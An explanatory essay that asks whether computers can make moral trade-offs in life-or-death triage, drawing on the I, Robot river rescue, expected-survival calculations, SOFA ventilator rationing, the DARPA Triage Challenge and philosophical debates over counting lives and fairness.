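# Whether a computer can make moral trade-offs in life-or-death emergencies

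## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Machine ethics is the study of how computers and robots ought to behave when their actions affect people. One of its long-standing problems concerns emergencies in which a rescuer cannot reach everyone. Popular discussion of this problem often begins with a scene from the 2004 science fiction film *I, Robot*, set in Chicago in 2035. Two cars have gone into a river, with Del Spooner, a police detective, trapped in one and a twelve-year-old girl, Sarah, in the other. A robot wrenches open Spooner's door. He shouts at it to save the girl, but it pulls him out and she dies.

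Spooner later tells the story to a robot psychologist, who starts to explain that the robot must have made a calculation. Spooner already knows that the robot put his chance of survival at 45% and the girl's at 11%, which made him the logical choice. He replies that 11% was more than enough, and that "a human being would have known that".

Spooner's accusation against the robot is less clear than it sounds. In *There Is No “I” in “Robot”*, the philosopher Grau (2011) uses the film to think about the morality of machines, and he is not sure that Spooner's complaint makes sense. One possible reading is that the robot miscalculated. The girl had more years ahead of her than Spooner and more people who would have grieved for her, so a small chance of saving her was worth more than a larger chance of saving him. Since her chance of survival was 11% and his was 45%, her survival would have to count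 for more than about 4.1 times as much as his. Grau thinks this reading is a bit of a stretch. He thinks it more likely that Spooner objects to any calculation, and would have objected just as much to one that favoured the girl.

The popular claim inspired by scenes like this goes further than Spooner does. People say a computer can only pick the highest survival percentage, while a human can weigh what is right and take a creative risk to save everyone. The creative risk is not in the film, where nobody proposes a plan for getting both of them out. The claim about humans is also open to doubt. *Can Robots Make Moral Decisions?*, in The Daily Beast, repeats Spooner's line about what a human would have known and then questions whether we really would.

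### Terms

Triage means deciding who gets help first in an emergency when rescuers cannot help everyone at once. Any number of injured people can require triage if resources are scarce. For example, a car accident with four patients is a mass-casualty incident in a district with two ambulances but not in a better-equipped one, according to Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency planners. In such an incident, crews treat the most life-threatening injuries first and let lesser ones wait, and people with little or no chance of survival may get no care.

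Human triage also follows rules, which matters when comparing it with a computer's choices. *Triage in Medicine, Part II* (Moskop and Iserson, 2007) points out that triage officers assign patients to categories without asking for their consent, but must follow established criteria when they do. They cannot promise any one patient the loyalty that a doctor ordinarily owes. In this respect, the robot that ignored Spooner's shouting was fairly similar to a human officer following a protocol.

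A survival probability is a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%) that expresses how likely a person is to live. A probability of 45% means that if a hundred people were in Spooner's position and a rescuer went to each of them, about 45 would survive, though each person would either live or die. The figures in the film are suspiciously exact. Disasters are often unfamiliar and chaotic, and they change quickly, so officers may find it hard to predict the results of their choices, as Moskop and Iserson note. A real rescuer at the river would have had little more than a rough impression of two cars.

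The expected number of survivors under a plan is the sum of everyone's chances of survival. Suppose a boat crew can make one trip in a flood. If it goes to the pier, two people there have a 50% chance each and a third person, left on a roof, has 20%. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2, or 1.2 expected survivors. If the crew goes to the roof instead, the person there has a 90% chance and the two on the pier have 10% each, which gives 1.1. These figures are averages over many similar floods, and they include the people the crew leaves behind. At the river in the film, if whoever stays in the water is certain to drown, the robot's plan has 0.45 expected survivors and Spooner's has 0.11.

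An objective function is the quantity that a program's makers build or train it to make as large as possible. They can choose expected survivors, but they don't have to. Human triage systems also differ in their goals. Moskop and Iserson contrast a disaster system whose goal is to save as many lives as possible with a military one whose goal is to return as many soldiers as possible to combat. For example, suppose one surgeon has two wounded soldiers to treat. One has a chest wound and will die within the hour without an operation. The other has a gash in the arm and could be back at the front by evening if someone stitched it now. Given the same facts, a program that maximises lives saved would send the surgeon to the soldier with the chest wound, while one that maximises soldiers returned to duty would send the surgeon to the soldier with the gashed arm.

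A language model is an AI system that has learned from text to answer questions and reason in words. Its developers first train it to predict how passages of writing continue, then train it further to make its answers useful to people. Someone can describe the two cars to it in a few sentences, ask whom to save, and get back a choice with reasons. Unlike the robot that most people picture, it can do this without any code that ranks drowning people by their chances of survival. Its objective function concerns the text it produced in training, and one has to ask it to find out how it will treat survival figures.

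### Four separate claims

The popular claim runs together four assertions, any of which could be true while the others are false.

1. The maximising claim: a computer can only maximise survival figures.
2. The risk claim: a computer will not risk some lives for a chance to save all.
3. The invention claim: a computer cannot invent a rescue that nobody has listed for it.
4. The judgement claim: even when a computer chooses well, it does not judge morally.

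People who make the maximising claim have a fair picture of how many programs work. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, describes a checkers program written by A. L. Samuel. On its turn, the program looks a few moves ahead, scores each resulting board, and uses the scores to pick its move. Each score is a weighted sum, with different weights for different arrangements of pieces. The program adjusts the weights by playing many games, some against itself, and it improved until it beat a champion. The robot at the river works in roughly the same way, but with trapped people instead of boards and chances of survival instead of scores. The maximising claim is that a computer in an emergency can only choose this way, however elaborate it becomes, so it cannot take into account a promise to one of the victims or the fact that another has waited longest. A similar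 but weaker claim is that a computer must always maximise something. Under the weaker claim, a computer could take the promise into account if someone included it in what the computer maximises.

To illustrate the risk claim, suppose four miners are trapped behind a rockfall. Digging a slow tunnel will certainly save three of them but reach the fourth too late. A blast may free all four or bring the roof down on them all. The risk claim is that a computer will always dig the tunnel, whereas a human rescuer may find it unacceptable to leave the fourth miner to die and choose the blast. This does not follow from the maximising claim, because the blast has more expected survivors than the tunnel if it is likely enough to work. Someone could also make the risk claim about a computer that is cautious by habit and does not maximise anything.

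The invention claim concerns the option set, the list of actions a decision-maker chooses from. In checkers, the rules fix the legal moves, and a program can list them all. There is no such list for a rescuer facing two cars in a river. Someone on the bank might see that the man could swim if his door were open, free him in a few seconds, and then go to the girl. If a computer can only score the options it is given, it will never come up with a plan like that, however well it scores them. Some professional opinion holds that good triage officers need this ability to think of new options. A list of ten traits that Moskop and Iserson take from an earlier author includes "imaginative and creative problem solving".

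Someone who makes the judgement claim can accept everything so far. Even if a computer picked the person a wise rescuer would have picked, and gave the same reasons, on this view it would not have judged, because judging takes something the computer lacks. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022), in *Digital Humanism*, side with Spooner and hold that a digital computer could at best simulate moral judgement. Moor uses "decide" broadly, to mean examining possible courses of action, evaluating them and selecting one, and he counts Samuel's program as a clear case. He does not require consciousness, since people choose their clothes and steer through heavy traffic without noticing that they are deciding anything. A defender of the judgement claim can accept that computers decide in this sense and still deny that they make moral judgements.

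### Cannot, does not at present, should not be allowed to

The meaning of each of the four claims depends on its verb, and much of the popular argument shifts from one verb to another. Spooner has seen one robot act in one river, which is evidence of what that robot did. When he dismisses robots in general as "lights and clockwork", a phrase The Daily Beast singles out, he is making a claim about what any machine could ever do.

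"Cannot" is the strongest of the verbs. The best-known result of that strength in computer science is that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever (the halting problem). Moor remarks that the same limit seems to apply to human beings. To separate computers from people, a "cannot" claim has to be true of every possible computer and false of at least some people. Establishing that requires a general argument, not just examples of machines that fail, while a single machine that succeeds is enough to refute it.

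The claim that a computer does not at present make moral trade-offs has to be tested, and the results go out of date. The Daily Beast reports that a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory programmed a robot to keep stand-ins for people, called H-bots, out of danger. When one H-bot was heading for danger, the robot pushed it out of the way. When two were heading for danger, the robot failed in 42% of cases to settle on either, and lost both. This result seems too weak to support the article's view of how much a robot needs morality to choose whom to save, because a rule as crude as "go to the nearer one and stay with it" would probably have changed the figure a great deal without making the robot any more moral. Moor observed in 1979 that computers were not good punsters, which was fair at the time, and he was careful not to conclude that they never would be.

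He also argues that how we test competence should depend on how clear the standard is. Where the standard is clear, as in betting on horses, a record of wins and losses shows how competent the bettor is, and the bettor's reasons hardly matter. Where it is fuzzy, as when a professor grades essays, the justifications matter more. His example of a program that could give justifications is MYCIN, which advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its conclusions. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. Rescue is awkward to test because it involves both kinds of standard. We can clearly tell whether the person lived, but we may not be able to tell whether the rescuer went to the right person.

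The claim that computers "should not be allowed to" make these trade-offs is about authority, so a test of ability cannot settle it alone. Moor separates the power to make a decision from the ability to make it. Many people might be able to make a president's decisions, for example, but only one person at a time has the power to do so. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made the prohibition famous. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he held that we should never let computers make important decisions, because they will always lack qualities such as compassion and wisdom. Yet in a passage on judges and psychiatrists that Moor quotes, he allowed that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions. He objected to the basis on which they would reach them, which he thought no human being should accept.

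Governments have since endorsed a milder version. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. One provision, as quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". "As a rule" leaves room for exceptions, and the provision includes no claim about whether an AI system would choose badly.

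Moor would not go even that far. If a computer made certain medical decisions much better than people do, and so saved many lives, he thinks there would be a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, even if some people wanted to keep the decision for themselves. He insists that humans remain responsible and must keep asking how competent the computer is and how that competence has been shown. The only decisions he would always withhold from computers are what our basic goals and values should be and which take priority. For a triage program, this roughly means that people must choose the objective function.

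## What it means to maximise expected survival

The robot in the film compares survival chances of 45% and 11% and goes to the person with the higher chance. A program that maximised expected survivors would sometimes go to the other person, because it would also have to account for each person's chance of surviving without help.

Write p for a person's chance of survival if a rescuer helps them, and q for their chance if nobody does. The expected number of survivors under any plan is then:

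expected survivors = (sum of p over the people helped) + (sum of q over the people not helped)

There is a more useful way to arrange the same total. If nobody got any help, expected survivors would be the sum of everyone's q. Helping a person replaces their q with their p, which adds p − q to the total:

expected survivors = (sum of q over everyone) + (sum of p − q over the people helped)

The first sum is the same under every plan, so only the second can make one plan better than another. The difference p − q is the person's survival gain. A rescuer who can help only one person and wants the most expected survivors should help whoever has the largest gain. Helping someone whose chance of survival would rise from 94% to 95% gains one percentage point, while helping someone whose chance would rise from 5% to 30% gains 25 points, even though that person is much less likely to survive either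 way.

If anyone left in the river will drown, q is zero for both people in the film, each person's gain equals their chance of survival if rescued, and the robot's choice is right by its own standard. But if the man has a 40% chance of getting out of the car by himself, his gain from a rescue is only 0.05, while the girl's is still 0.11. Expected survivors are then 0.11 + 0.40, or 0.51, if the robot goes to the girl and 0.45 if it goes to the man, so under the same rule it should go to the girl.

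| The man's chance of escaping alone | Expected survivors if the robot rescues him | Expected survivors if the robot rescues her |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 34% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 40% | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The tipping point is 34%, where Spooner's gain falls to 0.11. He was an adult police officer and conscious enough to shout instructions, so a chance that high isn't absurd.

Spooner also never makes clear whether his 45% assumes a rescue. If it was his chance without one, the robot's reasoning was worse than he thought. Suppose a rescue would raise either person's chance of survival to 60%. He would gain 15 points and the girl would gain 49, so a competent maximiser would have gone to her first.

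The formula works even when people's fates are linked. If two people on the same pier will live or die together, the average number of survivors is still the sum of their chances, though the results will vary more from one flood to the next. Whether that variation should matter is a question about risk. Scarce equipment complicates the calculation more, because each patient's gain has to be weighed against the resources used. If one patient needs a ventilator for twenty days, and it raises their chance of survival by 0.6, two others who need it for ten days each could use it one after the other in the same time. If each of them gains 0.4, their combined gain is 0.8.

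### Triage in the field

Emergency medicine reached much the same rule without using algebra. Moskop and Iserson describe triage systems as withholding resources from patients whose injuries are either too severe to treat successfully or too minor to need treatment. Treatment gives both groups only a small survival gain, because p is low for the first group and q is high for the second.

The best triage rule depends on what officers can tell about the wounded. Larrey, a surgeon in Napoleon's armies, held that the most severely wounded should be treated first. This seems more efficient than treating soldiers at random or in order of arrival. But if many of the worst wounds are mortal, and officers can recognise which, they will save more people by putting those cases off. The same goes for wounds that are treatable only with enormous resources, if officers can recognise those too.

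START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) is a protocol that ambulance crews use at mass-casualty scenes. The rescuer first tells everyone who can walk to go to a particular spot. Those who get there are given a green tag and wait. The rescuer then runs a few checks on each remaining person, stopping as soon as one determines the tag's colour.

1. If the person is not breathing, the rescuer opens the airway. Someone who then starts to breathe gets a red tag, for immediate treatment. Someone who does not gets a black tag.
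2. If the person is taking more than 30 breaths a minute, the tag is red.
3. If there is no pulse at the wrist, or blood takes more than two seconds to return to a fingernail after the rescuer presses it, the tag is red.
4. If the person cannot follow a simple command, such as squeezing the rescuer's hand, the tag is red.
5. Anyone still without a tag gets a yellow one, which means that treatment can wait.

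START uses no percentages, and a crew can apply it in under a minute per person, but its colours roughly rank people by how much help improves their chance of survival. People with green tags will probably live without help, people with black tags will probably die even with it, and people with red tags are those for whom the next half hour matters most. The cut-offs don't fit every patient. A frightened person with a broken wrist can easily take 32 breaths a minute, which is above the red-tag cut-off of 30.

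A patient given a black tag by mistake may die as a result, and the people handing out tags in the field usually have less training than the senior surgeons and emergency physicians who do triage in hospitals. Moskop and Iserson report a proposal within START to give a blue tag to patients whom the crew expects to die, and to treat them after the red group but before the yellow, so that nobody is left to die because of a triage error. Some people with yellow tags would then wait longer while crews treated patients who died anyway. Anyone who accepts that delay has made a moral judgement about which mistakes are worse.

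### SOFA and the shortage of ventilators

Hospitals faced the same problem in early 2020. According to *Systemising triage* (Meier, 2022), more than ten people were competing for each intensive care bed in some parts of Italy, and doctors had to choose among them before anyone had drafted a protocol. A correspondent who asked the doctors how they were choosing recalled that "my questions were met with silence".

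Many authorities turned to the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, which a European working group had developed in 1994 to describe how badly the organs of patients with sepsis were failing. Doctors score each of six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, heart and circulation, nervous system, kidneys) from 0 to 4, using the worst readings of the past 24 hours. They add these up to get a total from 0 to 24, where higher is worse. One survey found that 20 of 26 ventilator policies for COVID-19 used the score, according to *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*.

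The rules differed in detail, but the usual procedure was for doctors to establish that a patient needed a ventilator, calculate the patient's SOFA score, group patients with similar scores into bands, and offer ventilators to the lowest band first. Under some policies, a high enough score ruled a patient out.

The SOFA rule ranks people by p, their chance of survival with treatment. This maximises expected survivors only if everyone in the queue will die without a ventilator, the same assumption that made the robot right at the river. Suppose a patient with a low score has a 90% chance of survival on a ventilator and 60% on an oxygen mask, while a patient with a higher score has a 60% chance on a ventilator and 5% on a mask. The rule gives the ventilator to the first patient, but the second would gain nearly twice as much from it, 55 percentage points rather than 30. Doctors can reduce this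 problem by being strict about who needs a ventilator, but they can't easily remove it, because hospital records show what happened to patients under the care they received and give little evidence of what would have happened without it.

### How well SOFA predicted deaths

Researchers usually measure how well a score like this predicts death by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a worse score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a score that perfectly separates the two groups has an AUC of 1.

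SOFA predicted deaths poorly among patients with COVID-19 who were about to go on a ventilator. *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)* cites an AUC of 0.59 for SOFA data collected in the 48 hours before intubation, the insertion of the breathing tube. *Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model* describes a much larger group, 15,112 patients at 86 American centres, in which SOFA before intubation was poor at distinguishing survivors from non-survivors, and worse than age. The study that reported the survey of policies also found that age predicted deaths better than SOFA did.

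Some studies had different results. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.883 for 320 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia and severe respiratory distress at Henry Ford Hospital. Everyone who scored below 2 survived, and everyone who scored above 11 died. *Predictive Value of SOFA and qSOFA for In-Hospital Mortality in COVID-19 Patients* reports an AUC of 0.800 for 133 patients at a Romanian hospital.

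I would give these less weight than the poor results, because it is easier to use a score to separate the mildly ill from the dying than to rank people who are all gravely ill. That is a judgement about relevance.

Patients competing for a ventilator are in the second situation. Only 111 of the 320 patients at Henry Ford needed intubation, and the Romanian group included people who were ill enough for hospital but not nearly ill enough for intensive care. The Romanian death rate was 13.5%, so that study's findings are also based on only about 18 deaths.

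How well a score predicts survival also depends on when it is measured. In *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality*, the first SOFA score had an AUC of 0.57, while the average over the whole stay in intensive care had an AUC of 0.77. Doctors can't use that average to decide whom to admit, because it isn't known until the stay is over, but a running average could help them decide whether to continue treatment.

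A plausible medical reason for the weak results is that COVID-19 mostly killed through the lungs, which account for at most 4 of SOFA's 24 points. A patient whose lungs have failed completely but whose other organs work normally can score lower than one with moderate trouble in three organs.

Suppose a hospital has one ventilator for every two patients, and in each pair one would survive on it and the other would die regardless. Over a hundred pairs, tossing a coin saves about 50 people, a score with an AUC of 0.59 saves about 59, and one with an AUC of 0.883 saves about 88. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, a multicentre study of patients on life support, found an AUC of only 0.54 for SOFA in the group it used to check its results. At that AUC, using SOFA saves about four more people per hundred pairs than tossing a coin, a small gain to weigh against whatever fairness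 a coin toss has.

The same study found that adding age raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.62, which means eight more pairs in every hundred were ranked correctly. Ten more years of age raised the odds of death about as much as 2.6 extra SOFA points. Sorting patients into SOFA bands, as many policies did, lowered the AUC from 0.61 to 0.57 in the group the researchers used to build their score. So a planner who cares only about the expected number of survivors should drop the bands and include age. Many planners refuse to include age because they think it unfair to older patients, and they accept less accurate predictions as a result.

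### What machines measure in the DARPA Triage Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has spent three years running a competition for machines that help with triage. Its programme manager, Jeremy Pamplin, said in an announcement by DARPA (2025) that the goal was to get limited resources to the right patients in time "to maximize survival", but the machines' scores measure something narrower than survival.

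In DARPA's *systems competition*, the 2026 final for robots and drones, machines had to find casualties, judge who was severely injured, and identify injuries and alertness. They could also estimate heart and breathing rates from a distance. In a further exercise, they worked alongside medics. Finding casualties quickly and accurately before they "died" counted for 25% of the score for that exercise, and sorting them quickly and accurately for another 25%. The share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time counted for 20%, and two measures of evacuation for the remaining 30%. A team that wanted to win would maximise this weighted score, using weights that DARPA chose.

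RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million top prize on 13 November (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…*). Its drones and robot dogs carry cameras, radar and microphones, and send their assessments to medics' tablets as coloured pins on a map. The medics then work out whom to treat first (Tucker, 2026, *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*).

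DARPA's data competition comes closer to estimating survival gain. Teams trained programs on more than 6,000 trauma cases to predict which patients would need a life-saving intervention. This is more useful for triage than predicting who is likely to die, because a patient who is likely to die may be beyond help. In the final, the programs also had to adjust their recommendations to the resources available.

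### Which survival figure to maximise

Even with perfect forecasts, someone would have to decide which outcome to forecast. Meier compared 13 national triage guidelines from the pandemic and found that they differ in the outcome they use. The Critical Care Society of Southern Africa wants as many patients as possible to survive to hospital discharge and beyond. The Austrian, German and Swiss bodies look at whether a patient will leave intensive care alive. The Canadian Medical Association wants to save the most lives and the most years of life, and the British, Irish and Pakistani guidelines have similar aims.

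Maximising the expected number of lives saved and maximising the expected years of life saved can favour different patients. Suppose two patients need the last bed and both will die without it. One has a 60% chance of surviving with the bed and would then live about 5 years. The other has a 45% chance and would live about 30. Giving the bed to the first patient maximises expected lives saved (0.60 against 0.45), but giving it to the second maximises expected years of life (13.5 against 3). A computer can calculate both, but the calculations don't determine which goal it should use.

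Quality of life is another possible goal. The Australian and New Zealand, Belgian and Swedish bodies include it among several goals, while the Austrian, Swiss and Canadian bodies reject it. The Canadian body objects partly because doctors in an emergency don't have the information to assess it, and gathering that information takes too long.

The time horizon can also reverse a ranking. A patient with advanced cancer might have a 70% chance of leaving hospital alive but only a 10% chance of being alive a year later, while someone else has 50% and 45%. The first edition of the Swiss guidelines required doctors to refuse intensive care to anyone with a life expectancy under 12 months, but the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences later removed this requirement. A hospital can also adopt a time horizon without discussing it, by using a score that researchers tested against deaths within 28 days.

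Someone must also decide whose survival to count. Moskop and Iserson ask whether a triage officer should consider only the patients present or also those who will arrive soon, and they note that a utilitarian has to include both. A bed that one patient will occupy for three weeks is unavailable to everyone who arrives in that time. By the same reasoning, treating a nurse may save the patients she later treats. Three of the guidelines Meier compares give some priority to health workers, and the British one extends it to people who maintain critical infrastructure or produce medicines.

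Maximising expected survival also requires deciding how much error to accept. Sekulić, Likić and Matas (2020), in *How to allocate intensive care resources during the COVID-19 pandemic*, argue that nobody has the right to move a ventilator from one patient to another with better prospects, because predicting outcomes in intensive care is "still not an exact science". The SOFA results confirm that prediction is inexact. But leaving the ventilator where it is also relies on a guess about who will live, and that guess may be worse. Their conclusion therefore also needs the premise that taking treatment away from someone is worse than never giving it. People who accept that premise would presumably object to moving the ventilator even if the forecasts were excellent.

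### When a chance is too small

Doctors call a treatment futile when they think it has no realistic prospect of achieving its aim. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) distinguish two problems with defining futility by a low probability of benefit: estimating the probability, and deciding how low it must be before treatment is no longer justified. AI might help a good deal with the first, but more data will not solve the second. Prince and colleagues call cut-offs of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% arbitrary, and add that a patient may reasonably want a treatment with a very small chance of success when the alternative is certain death.

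Maximising expected survivors does not set a minimum chance of survival for treatment. If a bed is free and nobody else needs it, treating a patient with a 1% chance of survival adds 0.01 expected survivors, so a strict maximiser would treat them. If someone with a 30% chance arrives and there is only one bed, the maximiser would give it to the newcomer, even though the first patient's chance has not changed. A hospital that refuses treatment below 1% even when beds are empty must have some other reason, such as cost or the suffering that treatment causes.

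Prince and colleagues note that doctors sometimes tell a patient that treatment is futile, so that the patient believes nothing can be done, when the main reason for withholding it is that it would use too much money or equipment. A family who hears only "futile" is likely to take it as a medical fact, but they could dispute the hospital's priorities if they knew the real reason.

The probability of survival is also hard to estimate, because a judgement that treatment is futile can cause the deaths it predicts. Suppose 100 patients have a condition that 10% would survive with full treatment. Doctors believe the condition is nearly hopeless and withdraw treatment from 80 of them, chosen without regard to their individual prospects, and all 80 die. Two of the other 20 survive, so the hospital's records show a survival rate of 2%. A program that learns from those records will estimate 2%, and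 if the hospital treats anything under 5% as futile, doctors who follow the program will withdraw treatment from all of the next hundred patients. None of them will survive, which will make the program look extremely accurate.

Prince and colleagues regard this as one of the main risks of using AI here. It affects doctors' experience too, since a doctor who has never seen anyone survive a condition may never have seen anyone treated for it to the end. Findings like the one from Henry Ford, where every patient with a score above 11 died, also need care for this reason. The result would look the same whether the patients were beyond help or doctors had stopped treating some of them early.

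They still think that AI could ethically help to prevent or settle disputes about whether treatment is futile, depending on how hospitals and governments integrate and regulate it. Part of their case is that doctors and committees already make these decisions, often in opaque and inconsistent ways, and under different legal rules. In Texas, a doctor who has consulted an ethics committee may withdraw treatment as futile, while in Canada an independent board or the person who decides on the patient's behalf has the final say. A program could combine the many relevant factors more consistently under whichever approach a hospital uses.

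The maximising claim is therefore wrong about where humans and computers differ. A doctor who gave ventilators to patients in the lowest SOFA band in 2020 was also following percentages, usually ones that somebody else had chosen. Whoever chose survival to discharge as the measure, rather than years of life or survival at twelve months, made a moral trade-off before the first patient arrived.

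## Fairness and other moral reasons that survival figures omit

Doctors can try to save the most lives or the most years of life. Both are totals, but some moral reasons, such as fairness, do not depend on a total. Suppose two patients need the last ventilator. One will die whoever gets it, but the loser's family has less to complain about if the doctor draws lots than if the doctor simply prefers the other patient. If computers could act only on survival totals, they could not take account of such reasons, and the maximising claim would have some force.

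### Whether the numbers should count

The best-known attack on counting lives is Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Taurek imagines that he owns a supply of a life-saving drug and that six people will die without it. One of them needs all of it, and the other five need only a fifth each. If all six were strangers to him, he would flip a coin to give each a 50% chance of survival, though many people think it obvious that he should save the five. He would do the same if there were fifty people on one side and one on the other.

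In the case of the five, a coin toss has 3 expected survivors, against 5 for giving the five the drug. With fifty people, the figures are 25.5 and 50. Taurek doesn't think this difference should trouble him, because he denies that we can add up different people's losses in a way that matters morally.

Taurek first supposes that David owns the drug himself. He thinks David would do nothing wrong by taking it, although five people would die. If told that five deaths are worse than one, David could reasonably ask "worse for whom?" If David may put his own survival first, Taurek argues, then an owner who cares about David may do so on his behalf, and therefore has no duty to save the five just because there are more of them.

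Taurek also argues that people are not like valuable objects. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would rescue five from one room rather than one from another, because the five together are worth more to him. But he cares about a person's death because of what that person loses. Each of the five would lose a life, and none would lose more than David would. Similarly, he says, many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine.

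Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David may keep the drug because the life he would be giving up is his own. A rescuer who loses nothing either way does not have this justification. Parfit tests Taurek's reasoning with a choice between saving one stranger's life and saving another stranger's arm. Most of us think the second stranger may keep his arm, even if giving it up would save the first. By Taurek's reasoning, a third party may then save the arm and let the other person die. Taurek accepts this conclusion. Parfit expects that few others will, and he seems right.

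Parfit also thinks adding up suffering is straightforward. Fifty headaches involve more suffering than one, whether one person has them all or fifty people have one each, although in the second case nobody feels the whole amount. Taurek could say that the larger amount exists but doesn't matter morally. Apart from C. S. Lewis, Parfit could think of nobody else who held that view.

Taurek defends tossing a coin as a way of showing equal concern for everyone. Parfit answers that saving the larger group shows equal concern too: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." But counting each person as one isn't enough to establish that more count for more. A majority vote and a requirement of unanimity both give each voter one vote, yet they can produce opposite results. Taurek's coin toss also counts each person as one, so we need another reason to prefer saving the larger group.

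Frances Kamm offered such a reason in *Morality, Mortality* (1993). Suppose a rescuer can save either Ann or both Bob and Carol. It is worse if Bob and Carol both die than if only Bob dies, because that is worse for Carol and better for nobody. From an impartial point of view, Bob's death is as bad as Ann's. So it is worse if Bob and Carol die than if Ann dies. Kamm reaches this conclusion without adding one person's loss to another's. Taurek would have to reject the comparison between Ann's death and Bob's, because he doesn't accept that one death can be as bad as another except from somebody's point of view.

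Kamm doesn't think the worse outcome always settles what a rescuer should do, so she also gives an argument about complaints. If only Ann and Bob were in danger, the rescuer should toss a coin. If Carol is in danger alongside Bob and the rescuer still tosses a coin, Carol can complain that her presence made no difference to the decision. Taurek could answer that the coin takes account of Carol by giving her the same chance as the others. But Kamm's argument is awkward for him because it appeals to what one individual could say on her own behalf, a kind of reason he respects.

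It is less useful at the river in the film, where each car holds one person. The robot estimated Spooner's chance of survival to be 34 percentage points higher than Sarah's, but there is no third person who could complain of being ignored. Someone who wants the robot to follow the percentages has to rely on adding up chances.

*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes a position between Taurek's and Parfit's. It concedes that tossing a coin has some moral value and may be right when the two groups are nearly the same size, but denies that it is always right. Parfit agrees that there is some reason to toss the coin, but thinks the extra lives outweigh it. The same approach can apply to chances of survival. Tossing a coin between people with chances of 51% and 49% lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.01, a small loss for the sake of treating them equally. In the river case, it lowers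 the expected number by 0.17.

### Claims and lotteries

The philosopher John Broome explains why lotteries are fair by distinguishing claims, which are reasons to give someone a good because we owe it to them, from reasons of general benefit. Fairness, on his account, means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If a good can be divided, people with equal claims should get equal shares. A rescue can't be divided, but a rescuer can give each person a chance of it in proportion to their claim. This means a coin toss when two people's claims are equal, and otherwise a weighted lottery in which the person with the stronger claim has the better chance but can still lose.

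This theory covers only fairness, which would be a terrible guide on its own in an emergency. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as saying that people with equal claims receive perfect fairness if they all get the same amount of the good, even if they get none. A robot that left both people in the river would therefore have been perfectly fair. We need another reason to save anyone, such as the good it does, and that reason will sometimes conflict with fairness when we choose whom to save. Broome (1994), in *Fairness versus doing the most good*, analyses that conflict in the rationing of medical care. In Taurek's drug case, Broome sides with saving the five.

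It is also unclear what makes one claim stronger than another. A lottery weighted by chances of survival would be fair in Broome's sense only if people with better chances had stronger claims, which seems doubtful. Spooner and Sarah both need a rescuer to stay alive, and neither is owed more because of where the water has reached. If their claims are equal, fairness favours an even draw, and the weighted lottery is better understood as a compromise between fairness and saving lives. A promise to one of them might strengthen that person's claim, but nobody knows exactly how many extra lottery tickets a promise should add.

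People who want to maximise survivors also have a fairness argument. *The role of social justice in triage revisited* (Holzer, Biller-Andorno and Baumann, 2024) reports the view that a procedure which saves the most people is in everyone's interest beforehand. Suppose you know that you will be one of the two people in the river, but not which one. Your chance of surviving is 22.5% if the robot always goes to the person with the better chance, and 14% if it tosses a coin. You and the other person would both have a selfish reason to prefer the first rule.

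The argument works only for people who don't know which position they will be in. Someone with a chronic lung disease already knows that she will probably be the patient with the lower chance, so a rule that favours higher chances is not in her interest.

### The young and the worst off

Spooner thinks that the robot should have saved the child. One argument for preferring the young is that they have more years ahead of them, but this only changes the total to maximise from lives to years of life. Another, often called the fair innings argument, is that they have had fewer years so far, and everyone should have the chance to live a full life. The two arguments would conflict if a 20-year-old with an incurable illness had five years left and a healthy 50-year-old had thirty-five. Counting future years favours the older person, while the fair innings argument favours the younger one.

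The fair innings argument is a way of giving priority to the worst off. In an example from Parfit, many people were in agony yesterday and face minor pain today, while one man had minor pain yesterday and faces agony today. He will be the worst off today, but over the two days he will have suffered no more than they have. Parfit thinks that in such cases we should compare whole lives to decide who is worst off. If we compare length of life in this way, Sarah is clearly worse off, since she would die at twelve. Triage officers who treat the sickest first use "worst off" more narrowly, to mean the person in the most serious condition now. Sarah's lower chance of survival suggests she is worse off in this sense too.

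It is hard to decide how much priority the worst off should get. If they always come first, the robot should try to save Sarah even if her chance is 0.1% and Spooner's is 99%, which hardly anyone would accept. If priority means giving her survival extra weight, it must count more than about 4.1 times as much as Spooner's before the robot should choose her. People who think a child's life should count three times as much as an adult's may sympathise with Spooner, but by that standard the robot was right to save him.

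### Disability and biased forecasts

Using survival figures can also be unfair to the people they describe. McKinney, McKinney and Swartz (2020), in *COVID-19, disability and the context of healthcare triage in South Africa*, argue that South Africa's pandemic policies could prevent many disabled people from getting intensive care. They accept that some disabled people, like some people without disabilities, are unlikely to benefit from it, but they object to the assumption that a person will benefit less simply because she has an impairment. They compare this assumption to "diagnostic overshadowing", in which doctors blame a disabled patient's impairment for all her other health problems.

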